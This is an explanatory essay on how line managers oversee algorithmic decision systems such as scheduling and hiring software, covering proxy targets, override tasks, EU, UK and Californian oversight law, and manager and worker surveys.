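# How line managers oversee algorithmic decision systems, and whether the role works

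## What line managers are asked to do when software makes the decisions

A line manager is directly responsible for a team's daily work and results. Frontline managers supervise workers, middle managers supervise other managers, and both answer to someone more senior for how their people perform. Their usual duties include allocating work and rotas, managing operating costs, checking quality and dealing with customers, according to *Line managers' role in supporting the people profession* (2020), a factsheet from CIPD, the professional body for human resources.

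An algorithmic decision system is software that makes or recommends decisions from data, using fixed rules, statistical prediction or AI. Researchers call it algorithmic management when software fully or partly automates tasks that managers used to do, such as instructing, monitoring and evaluating workers. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* sorts fifteen such uses into these three groups. Instruction includes allocating schedules and assigning clients to workers. Monitoring includes tracking work speed, location or fatigue. Evaluation includes setting targets, rewarding and sanctioning performance, and keeping leaderboards. These tools are common, though they need not use AI. In the OECD's survey, 90% of American managers said their firm had at least one. Other algorithmic decision systems affect a manager's results without instructing anyone, for example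 by ordering stock or setting prices.

The manager is left with oversight, which means watching a system's decisions with both the duty and the power to correct, stop or escalate them. The definition includes both because an organisation can give managers the duty without the power.

### Where the idea came from

In 1958 Leavitt and Whisler published "Management in the 1980's" in the *Harvard Business Review*. Pinsonneault and Kraemer (1993), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers*, place it among predictions of a drastic reduction in middle management, a milder claim than the complete disappearance it is reputed to have forecast. The reasoning was that middle managers mostly carried information between the top of a firm and its operations, and that computers would carry it instead. A few middle managers would rise to more creative work, most of those who stayed would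 find their jobs more routine, and the organisation would look like an hourglass. Simon and Newell went further in the same year, claiming that computers were about to reach "the exercise of judgment and intuition" (quoted in *The Impact of Computers on Management*).

Later studies produced conflicting results. Interviews in 19 insurance companies found that computers reduced the number of management levels, while at a shoe manufacturer clerical staff fell by 17% and managerial staff rose by more than 22%. Pinsonneault and Kraemer explained the conflict by who controlled decisions about computing and the wider organisation. Where top managers controlled both, they tended to use computers to cut middle managers; where those decisions were made lower down, middle managers used computers to increase their own numbers. This explanation has held up better than the headcount findings, although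 it rested on only one case study, and only one of the studies reporting a decrease defined "middle management".

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2015) coined the term "algorithmic management" in *Working with Machines* for the software, and the institutional arrangements around it, that had taken over managerial functions at the ride services Uber and Lyft. A few human managers in each city could oversee hundreds or thousands of drivers. A year later, Luca, Kleinberg and Mullainathan wrote about the reverse, people managing algorithms, in a *Harvard Business Review* article titled "Algorithms Need Managers, Too". Melnick (2016) welcomed the article in a blog post, *How to manage your algorithms*, because he had seen much attention to building predictive algorithms and nothing on how to manage them.

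### From recommendation to automatic execution

How much a manager can do depends on when the decision reaches them. Some software only recommends. For example, it might rank applicants for a shop job, and the manager chooses whom to interview. Other software carries out decisions itself. On Uber in 2014, a trip request went automatically to a nearby driver, who had 15 seconds to accept it, and no manager looked at the match first. Many workplace systems fall between the two, such as a scheduling program that drafts next week's rota and publishes it on Friday unless the manager changes it.

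Engineers have graded this range for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sets out a five-level scale for AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. Each level is named after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An approver hears from the agent only when it fails, reaches a risky step or needs permission, and the paper lists "meaningless approvals" as an unsolved problem at this level. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch. A line manager who becomes an observer therefore loses the ability to change a single decision and can only halt all of them.

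Software also differs in how it arrives at an action. *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (2026) distinguishes rule-based bots, which follow a script for situations their designers anticipated, from agents, which work towards a high-level goal. A manager can in principle learn a bot's script, but overseeing an agent requires knowing its goal and judging each step against it.

### How strategy reaches the system

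Senior managers choose a goal, such as good service. Designers then turn it into a proxy target, a measurable quantity that the system optimises in place of that goal, and add limits that the system may not break. The line manager usually sees only the resulting rota, without the goal or the target spelled out.

Suppose a shop's owners decide to compete on service. The designers of its scheduling system had data on wages, hours and customer numbers, but none on whether customers got the help they wanted. So the system minimises labour cost, subject only to having enough staff on the floor each hour to serve the forecast number of customers. If the forecast is 60 customers and one person can serve 20, the system schedules three people. It will not schedule a fourth, because three are enough to meet the requirement and a fourth would add cost.

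In practice, designers also work from the data they happen to have. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare about how they chose what their models should predict. They adjusted a candidate target until it seemed good enough on five criteria: validity (whether it measures what was intended), simplicity, predictability, portability and the resources it would require. They might replace a valid target that was hard to predict with an easier one. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, saw similar negotiation during fieldwork with a corporate data science team, which repeatedly reformulated its task as it learned what data existed and which outcomes it could predict.

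Neither study looked at staff scheduling, and fifteen interviews cannot show how common such substitutions are. But the studies do describe a plausible way for a target to drift from its goal without anyone deciding that it should or telling the person who has to work with the result.

### Missing the target and hitting the wrong one

Suppose a street market opens outside the invented shop on Saturday. The forecast for the early afternoon was 60 customers, but 120 arrive. The shop has three people working and needs six to stay within the system's limit. Anyone who compares the forecast with the door count can see that the system has missed its target.

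Now suppose that 60 customers come, as forecast. Three people serve them, labour cost is as low as the limit allows, and several customers who wanted advice give up and leave. The system has hit a target that does not serve the strategy, and its own reports will not show the problem. Guerdan and colleagues mention a similar medical case, in which designers use the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for the patient's need. Someone who receives little treatment costs little, however ill they are, so a model could predict cost very accurately and still put patients in the wrong order. *Algorithmic Management* (Jarrahi, Möhlmann and Lee, 2023) gives an office example. Microsoft's "productivity scores" showed managers how often employees sent emails and attended video meetings, which measures the quantity of activity but not the quality of the work.

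A target can also become outdated. Perhaps the shop competed on price when the designers set up the system, so minimal labour cost was a reasonable target for its strategy at the time.

The two failures need different repairs. When a system misses its target, better data or a single correction will help, and the correction improves the system's score. When the target is wrong, the same correction makes the score worse. A manager who adds a fourth person on a quiet Saturday, for example, has overspent by the only measure on the report. To fix the problem for good, someone has to change the target, which line managers can seldom do. Evidence that managers are good at spotting bad forecasts is therefore little guide to whether they can spot a bad target, or act on one.

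### The five tasks

The easiest way for a manager to prevent a bad decision is to correct the system's inputs beforehand. A rota depends on who is available, what their contracts allow and how many customers are forecast. The manager who hears about the street market on Wednesday can enter it. This takes local knowledge, some idea of which records the system actually uses, the right to edit them, and time, which may be the scarcest of these. CIPD observes that outsourcing routine personnel work has pushed record-keeping and data entry onto line managers, and that the organisation may lose an accurate picture of its staff where workloads or clumsy systems get in the way. Correct inputs help a system reach its target, but they do not help if the target is wrong. A manager could obtain the fourth person by entering a false customer forecast, but that would spoil the data for later forecasts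 and hide the real disagreement.

Judging exceptions means deciding whether a particular case differs from the ones the system handles well. Managers can contribute private information, meaning what they know about a case that is missing from the system's data, but they must also know what the data do contain. If the forecast already allows for school holidays, a manager who adds staff because of the holidays counts them twice. People can rely on a system too much, through automation bias (accepting its output without enough checking), or too little, through algorithm aversion (rejecting advice they would accept from a person). Jarrahi and colleagues argue that a productivity score becomes useful only when a manager has asked how good the work was and whether two jobs are similar enough to compare. To make these judgments, the manager needs the power to hold a decision back and enough time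 for each case, and 200 approvals an hour leaves 18 seconds for each.

Some exceptions need no action. When one does, the manager overrides the system, replacing its decision or recommendation with another. To do this, the manager needs a rough estimate of what each choice would cost and bring in, permission in the software, a budget for the alternative, and superiors who will tolerate the result. Managers sometimes have the authority to override only on paper. If a firm ties their bonuses to adherence (the share of the system's recommendations they carry out unchanged), every override costs them money, whether or not it was right. Lawyers apply a related test called meaningful human involvement, which requires that a reviewer be able to change a decision and actually consider it.

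Staff will ask their manager why they got the late shift, and somebody has to explain the decision. Lee and colleagues interviewed 21 drivers who had little direct contact with anyone at the company and whose app gave no reasons for assignments. One driver accepted pickups as far as 17 miles away after working out that few other drivers were on the road. Another turned down a request more than ten minutes away because three drivers appeared to be much closer to the passenger, and blamed the assignment on a technical fault. It may not have been a fault, since the companies also used factors other than distance. These are drivers' own accounts, and nobody compared explained assignments with unexplained ones, so they suggest that reasons affect cooperation but don't show by how much. They also cover only whether workers accept decisions, not whether targets are missed or wrong. To give reasons,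 a manager must know which factors drove a decision and be free to disclose them. If the explanation uncovers a mistake, the manager must also be able to reopen the case, since explaining the decision doesn't correct it.

Reporting faults upward is the only one of the five tasks that can correct a wrong target. The manager has to notice a pattern across many decisions, tell a bad forecast from a bad target, and describe the problem to people who can change the system. Records of past overrides and the reasons for them help a good deal. The manager needs only a reporting channel and protection from blame for using it, but whoever receives the report needs enough authority to change the target or instruct the supplier to change it. The necessary knowledge is harder to come by. CIPD notes that frontline managers often come up from operational jobs and may have no formal management education.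 They are likely to know the shop floor very well but understand very little about the scheduling system.

### Twenty extra hours

In the invented shop, the manager decides that the rota has too few staff for good service and adds 20 hours of staff time for the week. At a full cost of $18 an hour, that is $360. The shop's gross margin, the share of the sales price left after paying for the goods, is 30%. To cover the extra wages, it must sell $360 ÷ 0.30 = $1,200 more than it otherwise would.

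If the week's sales came in $1,200 above forecast, that would not show that the override worked, because sales vary anyway. Suppose the shop normally sells $60,000 a week, with a standard deviation around the forecast of $3,000, or 5%, and that sales follow a normal distribution. If the extra hours achieved nothing, sales would still beat the forecast by $1,200 or more in about 34% of weeks. If the hours brought in $2,400, twice what they needed to, sales would fall short of the $1,200 mark equally often. In either case, a manager who judged the override by whether one week's sales reached that mark would be wrong about a third of the time.

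More weeks would help, but slowly. Suppose the manager wants to distinguish a true gain of $2,400 from break-even, a difference of $1,200, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The standard formula gives 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (3,000 ÷ 1,200)² = 98 weeks with the extra hours and another 98 without them. In those nearly four years, the shop, its staff and probably its strategy will have changed.

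Even without random variation, the effect of the 20 added hours on sales would be hard to measure, because nobody can observe the same week without them. If the manager added them because a busy week seemed likely, some of the extra customers would have come anyway. Good service may lead to a sale months later, when a customer returns, or may only bring forward a purchase from the following week. Weekly sales are also a proxy for what the owners wanted.

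Whether the manager can tell if the added hours were justified also depends on which failure they were meant to correct. If the reason was the street market, a door count on Saturday would show whether the crowd came and whether the system's own limit required more staff. If the reason was that the shop gives too little advice, a customer count would not help, and the $360 appears on the labour report at once while any benefit is scattered over later sales. Head office is better placed to find out. If it added the hours in a random half of 50 similar shops each week, it would have about as many shop-weeks to compare after one month as this manager could collect in four years.

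## What the law requires of the people who oversee automated decisions

Several laws now require a person to take part in decisions when software affects whether someone is hired, paid, disciplined or dismissed. A few also describe what that person must be able to do. These laws bind the organisation, not the individual manager, so the organisation has to give the job to somebody. The line manager who already handles the team's appraisals and complaints is an obvious candidate.

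### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains the most detailed description of an overseer. It divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. An employer that buys software to rank job applicants is a deployer.

The oversight rules cover only "high-risk" systems. In employment, Annex III of the Act lists systems for recruiting people, deciding on promotion or dismissal, monitoring and evaluating performance, and allocating tasks according to someone's behaviour or personal traits. The invented shop's scheduling system is probably not on this list, because it assigns staff by availability and expected customer numbers. Software that orders stock or prices goods is not on it either. A program that only executes rules people wrote is also not covered, because the Act does not treat it as AI.

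*Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. An overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. The overseer must also be able to disregard or reverse any output, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room for argument about what a particular product needs.

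*Article 26*, also published by the European Commission, requires deployers, such as employers, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Several of the employer's other duties resemble a line manager's tasks. Where the employer controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. It must monitor the system, and if it has reason to think that normal use endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Those logs would help a manager show a pattern of bad rankings, although they need not record why anyone overrode a ranking.

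The article leaves employers free to organise their own resources. It sets no limit on how many cases one person may handle and no minimum time for each. "Necessary support" could well include time, but a court or regulator would have to decide that. An employer that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

None of these oversight duties applied in December 2026. They were due to start that August, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Legislators blamed late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. They did not change the wording of either article.

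Under the Omnibus, the Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market before the new date only once its design changes significantly. The relevant date is when the first unit of that type and model went on sale. A supplier could therefore launch a product for ranking applicants in 2026 and sell it unchanged to a new employer in 2029, and that employer would not have to comply with Article 26. Suppliers update software often, so how long a system stays exempt will depend largely on which updates regulators consider significant. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

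Article 4 has imposed a weaker duty since February 2025, requiring employers that use AI to attend to their staff's "AI literacy". The Omnibus softened this duty. Employers must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. So at the end of 2026 an employer had to offer a manager some help in understanding AI, but the Act did not yet require it to check that the manager understood enough to oversee a hiring system.

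### Decisions made solely by software

An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied across the EU since 2018. It binds any organisation that decides how to use personal data, including employers. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Dismissal would qualify, as would most rejections of job applications. Employers may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if legislation authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. When they rely on a contract or consent, they must let the person obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

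Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it does not apply if a manager takes a real part in the decision. To prevent employers from adding a reviewer for appearance's sake, the 2018 joint guidelines of Europe's data protection authorities require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. Dutch judges have since applied the rule to Uber's dismissal of drivers. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended the rule in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a ranking of applicants that managers almost always follow might count as the decision, but the case concerned loans, not jobs.

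As a side effect, the rule gives employers a reason to add a reviewer whether or not the reviewer improves anything. Someone dismissed by software alone can invoke Article 22, but if a manager glanced at the file for 18 seconds, that person may first have to argue that the manager's part was a formality, and the employer holds the evidence. The Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, which were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm White & Case.

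Britain still distinguishes solely automated decisions from others, but has relaxed the rules that apply to them. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR with four new articles, which took effect in February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Act does not define the phrase further, though ministers may do so by regulation.

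UK employers can now automate significant decisions on most of the legal grounds for using personal data, with tighter limits where the decision relies on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. They must tell people about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention if asked. A manager may therefore become involved only after the decision has been made, when someone complains.

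To keep a decision out of that category, the manager has to be involved earlier and do more. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, says in its guidance on AI that reviewers should weigh up and interpret a recommendation, look at all the available input data and take additional factors into account. They must also have the authority and competence to reject a recommendation. The additional factors can include a manager's private knowledge, for example that someone's sales fell because she was training two new colleagues.

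### California's two thresholds

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's No Robo Bosses Act on 30 September 2026, according to the California Employment Law Report, a legal blog. He had vetoed the first attempt in October 2025 as overly broad, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). That bill had also covered hiring and promotion, and HR Dive, a trade publication, reported that he objected to imposing notice requirements on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools".

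The new act binds employers and focuses on discipline and dismissal. According to *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), by the law firm CDF Labor Law, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, and if they rely on one primarily, they must arrange a human review, notify the worker and give access to data. Adding a reviewer therefore does not free an employer from every duty, though it might under the GDPR.

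In the second case, a person must "review and corroborate" the decision, according to *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours*, a news report republished by the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author. Corroborating a decision seems to require evidence other than the system's own score. A manager asked to confirm a dismissal for low productivity, for example, might check attendance records or speak to the worker.

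The act was not yet in effect in December 2026. A California law can take effect immediately only if two-thirds of each chamber votes for it, which means 54 votes in the Assembly. The Assembly's vote was 53 to 14, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, so under the state's ordinary timetable the act could take effect on 1 January 2027 at the earliest.

### Platform work and ordinary workplaces

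The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), the Platform Work Directive, gives overseers the strongest protection. It covers companies, such as ride-hailing and food delivery apps, that use automated systems to organise paid work by individuals at a customer's request, at least partly online. It does not cover a supermarket that schedules its cashiers by software.

Platforms must provide enough staff to oversee and evaluate how automated decisions affect workers. Those staff must have the competence, training and authority to do the job, including the power to override decisions. The directive also protects them from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing this work. Article 26 of the AI Act has no equivalent protection. Overseers need it because reversing many decisions slows the business down and implies that somebody bought or designed a poor system.

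A human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. This rule applies however much the software contributed, so a platform cannot avoid it by calling its system advisory. Workers can also demand an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, and discuss it with a contact person who has the competence and authority to clarify the reasons. The platform must give workers written reasons for the most serious decisions, including a refusal to pay, by the day the decision takes effect.

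If a worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks from the request to reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making it, or pay compensation if correction is impossible. A worker who asks for a review ten days after losing an account might therefore not receive an answer until day 24, after the deadline for correction on day 14.

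The directive also requires platforms to evaluate the effects of automated decisions with workers' representatives at least every two years. If they find a high risk of discrimination or an infringement of rights, they must take the steps needed to prevent a repetition, including modifying or abandoning the system if appropriate. Fines for breaching the data protection rules in these articles can reach the GDPR's upper limit of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

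All this depends on national law, because a directive binds governments, and a private company generally need not follow it until they have transposed it. Most of the 27 member states missed the deadline of 2 December 2026. In late November, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), a call for faster action, listed three countries that had transposed the directive (Italy, Slovakia and Estonia) and eight, including Germany, that had not published a draft. Two days after the deadline, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), on the Hungarian news site 444, added Lithuania to the three, citing a survey by EUobserver. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had transposed parts of the directive.

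The Commission can now take governments that missed the deadline to the Court of Justice, which can fine them. In 2025 the Court fined Germany €34 million for delays in implementing a different directive, on whistle-blowers. The prospect of a fine may make governments act sooner, but it does not oblige a German delivery company to give its reviewers any authority in the meantime.

National laws implementing the directive may also be weaker than the directive itself. *Платформы довольны* (2026), an article in the Estonian Russian-language business newspaper Деловые ведомости, described Estonia's draft law in July. A ministry adviser explained that a human would have to take part in dismissals, account blocks and limits on payment. The directive is stricter, since it requires a human to make these decisions. The newspaper was paraphrasing an official's account of a draft, so the law as passed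 may well be stricter than the article suggests.

Ordinary EU workplaces have no equivalent. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law on algorithmic management for all workers, requiring that people make decisions such as dismissal. The Commission had already begun consulting employers and unions about a Quality Jobs Act, which might cover the subject and which it planned to propose in late 2026. Employers would not be bound until the Parliament and national governments agreed on a law. If that law were a directive, each country would then have to write it into national law. Until then, the shops, warehouses and offices where most line managers work are covered only by the GDPR, national employment law and, from December 2027, the AI Act.

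### Where the law and the firm's strategy diverge

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The other laws also protect people affected by the decisions. None of these laws is meant to help a firm carry out its strategy, although the two aims often coincide.

A hiring tool that scores applicants by how closely their CVs resemble those of current staff might place a capable older woman near the bottom. A manager who notices and moves her up protects her from possible discrimination and may get the firm a better employee. Accurate records, an understanding of the system's limits and a working override help with both, so an employer that pays for them to satisfy a regulator can also use them for its own purposes.

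The aims diverge when a system treats everyone lawfully but pursues a target that no longer serves the business. For example, the hiring tool might have been built to find people who will stay for five years, and might do so reliably and fairly, but the firm has since moved into a new market and needs unfamiliar skills more than loyalty. Article 14 mainly equips an overseer to notice malfunctions and unexpected performance, and this tool has neither. The AI Act measures a system against its "intended purpose", which it defines as the use the provider intended. An employer could therefore comply with the whole Act while using a tool that works against the employer's current strategy.

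Protecting workers can also conflict directly with serving the business. A warehouse system may correctly identify the slowest worker, but she may be slow because of a disability that the employer must accommodate. An overseer who blocks her dismissal does what the law requires, but the system's score gets worse and the firm's costs may rise. Conversely, a manager might override a rota for sound commercial reasons and call people in at a few hours' notice, which helps customers but harms the staff these laws protect.

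The legal texts therefore deal mostly with systems that fail at their assigned task. They cover a system with the wrong target only when that target violates someone's rights, as when the platform directive requires a company to modify a discriminatory system. The directive's protection from dismissal is similarly limited. It covers people charged with overseeing how decisions affect workers, and would not help a shop manager whose superiors objected to $360 of extra wages.

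### Green's objection

Ben Green, a researcher on technology policy, doubts that oversight rules protect even the people they are meant for. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some banned decisions made solely by software, some required officials to keep their discretion, and others required meaningful human involvement. He argued that all three approaches rely on people to correct an algorithm's mistakes, which people mostly cannot do. The research he reviewed, much of it experimental, suggested that people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong and often make its results worse when they intervene.

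Green's second claim, which follows from the first, is that oversight rules legitimise systems that governments should perhaps not be using at all. If reviewers can't catch the errors, a rule that requires reviewers makes a faulty system look safe. An agency can then adopt a tool with known problems on the grounds that an official will have the last word. When something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame that official, who may have had no realistic chance of preventing it.

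Defenders of oversight can reply that a reviewer who lacks training, time or power was bound to fail, and that the remedy is to provide all three. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) lists what an effective overseer needs, which is enough power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that suit the role. Parts of the newer laws come close to this list. Article 26 requires competence, training, authority and support, and the platform directive adds sufficient staff and protection from reprisals. Many of the policies Green examined required much less.

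The requirement for sufficient staff is fairly easy to check, because a regulator could do it from the company's own records without deciding whether any single review was meaningful. Suppose a platform considers closing 1,000 accounts a month, and a fair review of each case takes 20 minutes, or about 333 hours in total. If a full-time reviewer has 150 hours a month for cases, the platform needs a little over two reviewers. If it employs only one, that person has nine minutes for each case.

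Training, time and authority do not by themselves answer Green's argument, however, because people who have them may still miss the errors. His argument is weaker where these resources make people noticeably better at finding errors. How much they help is an empirical question that the wording of a statute cannot settle, and the answer may vary by task. A manager may be able to spot a wrong attendance record in a dismissal file quite reliably but have little hope of seeing that a ranking of 400 applicants is biased.

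Green proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to show that it suits the decision and produce evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. The AI Act does part of this by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to document, before selling it, an assessment of the oversight measures it needs. But the provider makes that assessment for the product in general, before it knows which manager will oversee the system, how many cases she will get each hour or whether her bonus depends on agreeing with the system.

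## What managers report in surveys, including about supervising AI agents

The polling firm Ipsos questioned mid-level managers for an OECD employer survey between June and August 2024, covering 6,047 firms with at least 20 employees each in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States (De Micheli, Dente and colleagues, 2025, *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, a study for the European Parliament). The OECD describes the survey as the first to give representative figures for several countries. Mid-level managers can describe both the tools and their effect on daily work, but the sample leaves out the smallest employers.

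The OECD counts a firm as a user if it has software for any one of the fifteen uses, even if that software only collects data about workers, so an electronic time clock could be enough. By this standard, adoption was 90% in the United States, averaged 79% in the four European countries, and was 40% in Japan.

The countries differ even more in how many tools each firm has. More than three-quarters of American managers reported ten or more of the fifteen uses, while European firms typically had three to five and most Japanese firms that used any had one. In the European countries, 69% of firms used software to instruct workers and 67% to monitor them, but only 35% to evaluate them. Across all six countries, 23% used it to reward good performance and 14% to sanction poor performance. The headline figures are a poor guide to how many managers have serious decisions to oversee, because software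 that only records hours leaves little to override.

### Better decisions, by the managers' own account

Among managers whose firms use these tools, 60% said the tools had improved the quality of their decisions. They credited better information, greater speed and more autonomy. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025), the full paper on the survey, adds that managers often reported higher job satisfaction.

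The 60% figure comes from managers rating their own decisions, and a manager who feels better informed may not decide better. Suppose the manager of the invented shop gets a new screen showing sales and staff cost for every hour. She settles the rota in ten minutes instead of an hour and no longer needs head office's approval. She could truthfully report more information, speed and autonomy. But the screen does not show how many customers left without advice, so she might cut the fourth person from a quiet Saturday more confidently than before.

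"Better" is ambiguous too. It could mean that decisions came closer to the system's target or to what the firm wanted, and a single rating does not show which.

Managers also said that the tools had changed which skills they need. In the OECD survey, 60% reported a greater need for analytical skills, such as interpreting data and solving problems, and only 3% reported a smaller need. For social skills, such as listening, empathy and resolving conflicts, 32% reported a greater need. Both kinds of skill are useful for oversight, but these answers don't show whether managers have them. Among American firms that had not adopted the tools, lack of skills was the second most common reason for not adopting them, after cost.

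### The problems managers notice

Nearly two-thirds of managers using the tools reported at least one problem. The most common, reported by 28%, was unclear accountability when a decision is wrong. In addition, 27% said they could not follow the logic of the tools' decisions or recommendations, and 27% said the tools did not adequately protect workers' physical and mental health.

Managers who cannot follow a system's logic will struggle to explain its decisions or judge exceptions. Managers may also not know where to report an error if they do not know who is responsible for it.

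These percentages probably understate the problems, because managers can report only what they have noticed. Managers who accept a system's output without checking it will find few errors and may have few complaints. De Micheli and colleagues found that 10% of managers reported bias or discrimination, but bias could be rare, or managers could seldom detect it. American managers commonly believed that the tools made decisions less biased, whereas European and Japanese managers were more likely to see no effect or an increase in bias. American managers also reported the most problems overall, possibly because their tools were worse or because they had more of them.

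The OECD asked managers about five kinds of problem: bias, explainability, accountability, workers' health, and whether workers know about the software. None of these covers whether a system's target still serves the firm's strategy, so a manager whose system reliably optimises for the wrong goal could report no problems. The survey gives some evidence on whether managers understand their systems and know who is accountable for mistakes, but almost none on whether they would recognise a bad target.

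Nearly 90% of managers said their firm had at least one safeguard, such as guidelines (the most common), software audits, a complaints channel or consultation with workers. Almost two-thirds of firms said they consulted workers, but TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, points out that these consultations mainly involved managers. The survey recorded whether safeguards existed, but not whether they worked. Milanez has since studied consultation in a laboratory experiment.

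### Why workers give different answers

Surveys of workers produce much lower figures. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre commissioned telephone interviews with 70,316 people across the EU in late 2024 and early 2025. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports that 24% of workers had their shifts allocated automatically, 21% had their tasks allocated automatically, 10% received automated instructions, and 7% could have shifts cancelled automatically if their performance rating fell too low.

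Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, asked a similar question in a 2024 survey. Its report *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) found that 19% of employees said a computer program monitored their performance, 18% said one allocated their tasks and 10% said one set their working hours.

De Micheli and colleagues compare four surveys from 2024. The German figures from those surveys and the Joint Research Centre range from 16.5% to 78%.

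| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Mid-level managers, firms with 20 or more staff | Software for at least one of fifteen uses | 78% of firms |
| EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency | Whoever knew most about health and safety, workplaces with five or more staff | Systems that automatically allocate work or monitor performance | 16.5% of workplaces |
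| Eurobarometer, the EU's opinion poll | Workers, about their workplace | Digital tools for managing staff, from hiring to safety | 47.5% of workers |
| Eurofound, as analysed by De Micheli and colleagues | Workers, about themselves | A program that monitors performance, allocates tasks or sets hours | 38.1% of workers |
| Joint Research Centre, from Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues | Workers, about themselves | Shifts allocated automatically | 23% of workers |

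Managers report more adoption than workers do partly because a firm counts as an adopter even if it uses the software for only some of its workers. Suppose ten firms have 100 workers each, and nine of the firms use scheduling software for 25 workers each. If everyone answered accurately, managers would report adoption in 90% of firms, while 22.5% of workers would say that software schedules them.

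The wording of the questions explains at least as much of the variation between surveys. The OECD and EU-OSHA both surveyed employers, yet their figures for Germany differ by more than 60 percentage points. EU-OSHA included smaller workplaces, where such systems are rarer, but even among large companies across the EU it found only 28% using them. De Micheli and colleagues think the OECD's broader question probably explains the gap. Small differences in wording may also explain why the Joint Research Centre found automatic scheduling more than twice as common as Eurofound did. The centre asked whether a digital device automatically allocated people's shifts, while Eurofound asked whether a program determined when they worked. Someone whose manager writes the rota and sends it through an app might answer yes only to the first question.

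Researchers can get different totals from the same survey. De Micheli and colleagues calculate from Eurofound's data that algorithmic management affects 42.3% of EU workers. In Eurofound's *A new world of work*, 17% of all workers said a program monitored them to a large or some extent, 16% that one allocated their tasks and 10% that one set their hours. Those shares add up to 43%, so a total of 42.3% would mean that almost nobody experienced more than one of the three. De Micheli and colleagues' parliamentary study probably also counted answers weaker than "to some extent".

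De Micheli and colleagues observe that many managers believe their staff know about the software, but worker surveys suggest that a substantial number do not. In a Finnish survey published by FEPS, a think tank, fewer than half of respondents were satisfied with their employer's communication about algorithms or felt they could influence how the algorithms were used. An employee who does not know that a program drafted her rota cannot report it, so worker surveys may miss some systems. Readers of manager surveys, by contrast, overestimate the software's reach if they assume that a firm with one tool uses software to manage its whole workforce.

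Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues object to broad definitions for a related reason. Such definitions group a company that only records working time digitally with one that combines intrusive surveillance with automated instructions and scores, so an average over both gives little information about the effects of either.

### Good for the manager, harder for the team

Workers also describe the effects less favourably. Eurofound found that employees under algorithmic management reported higher demands, especially on the quantity and timing of their work, and were more likely to experience job strain, where demands exceed the resources to meet them. Performance monitoring had the most consistent link with poor health and well-being. Among employees already under strain, those also monitored by software reported more exhaustion and conflict between work and family.

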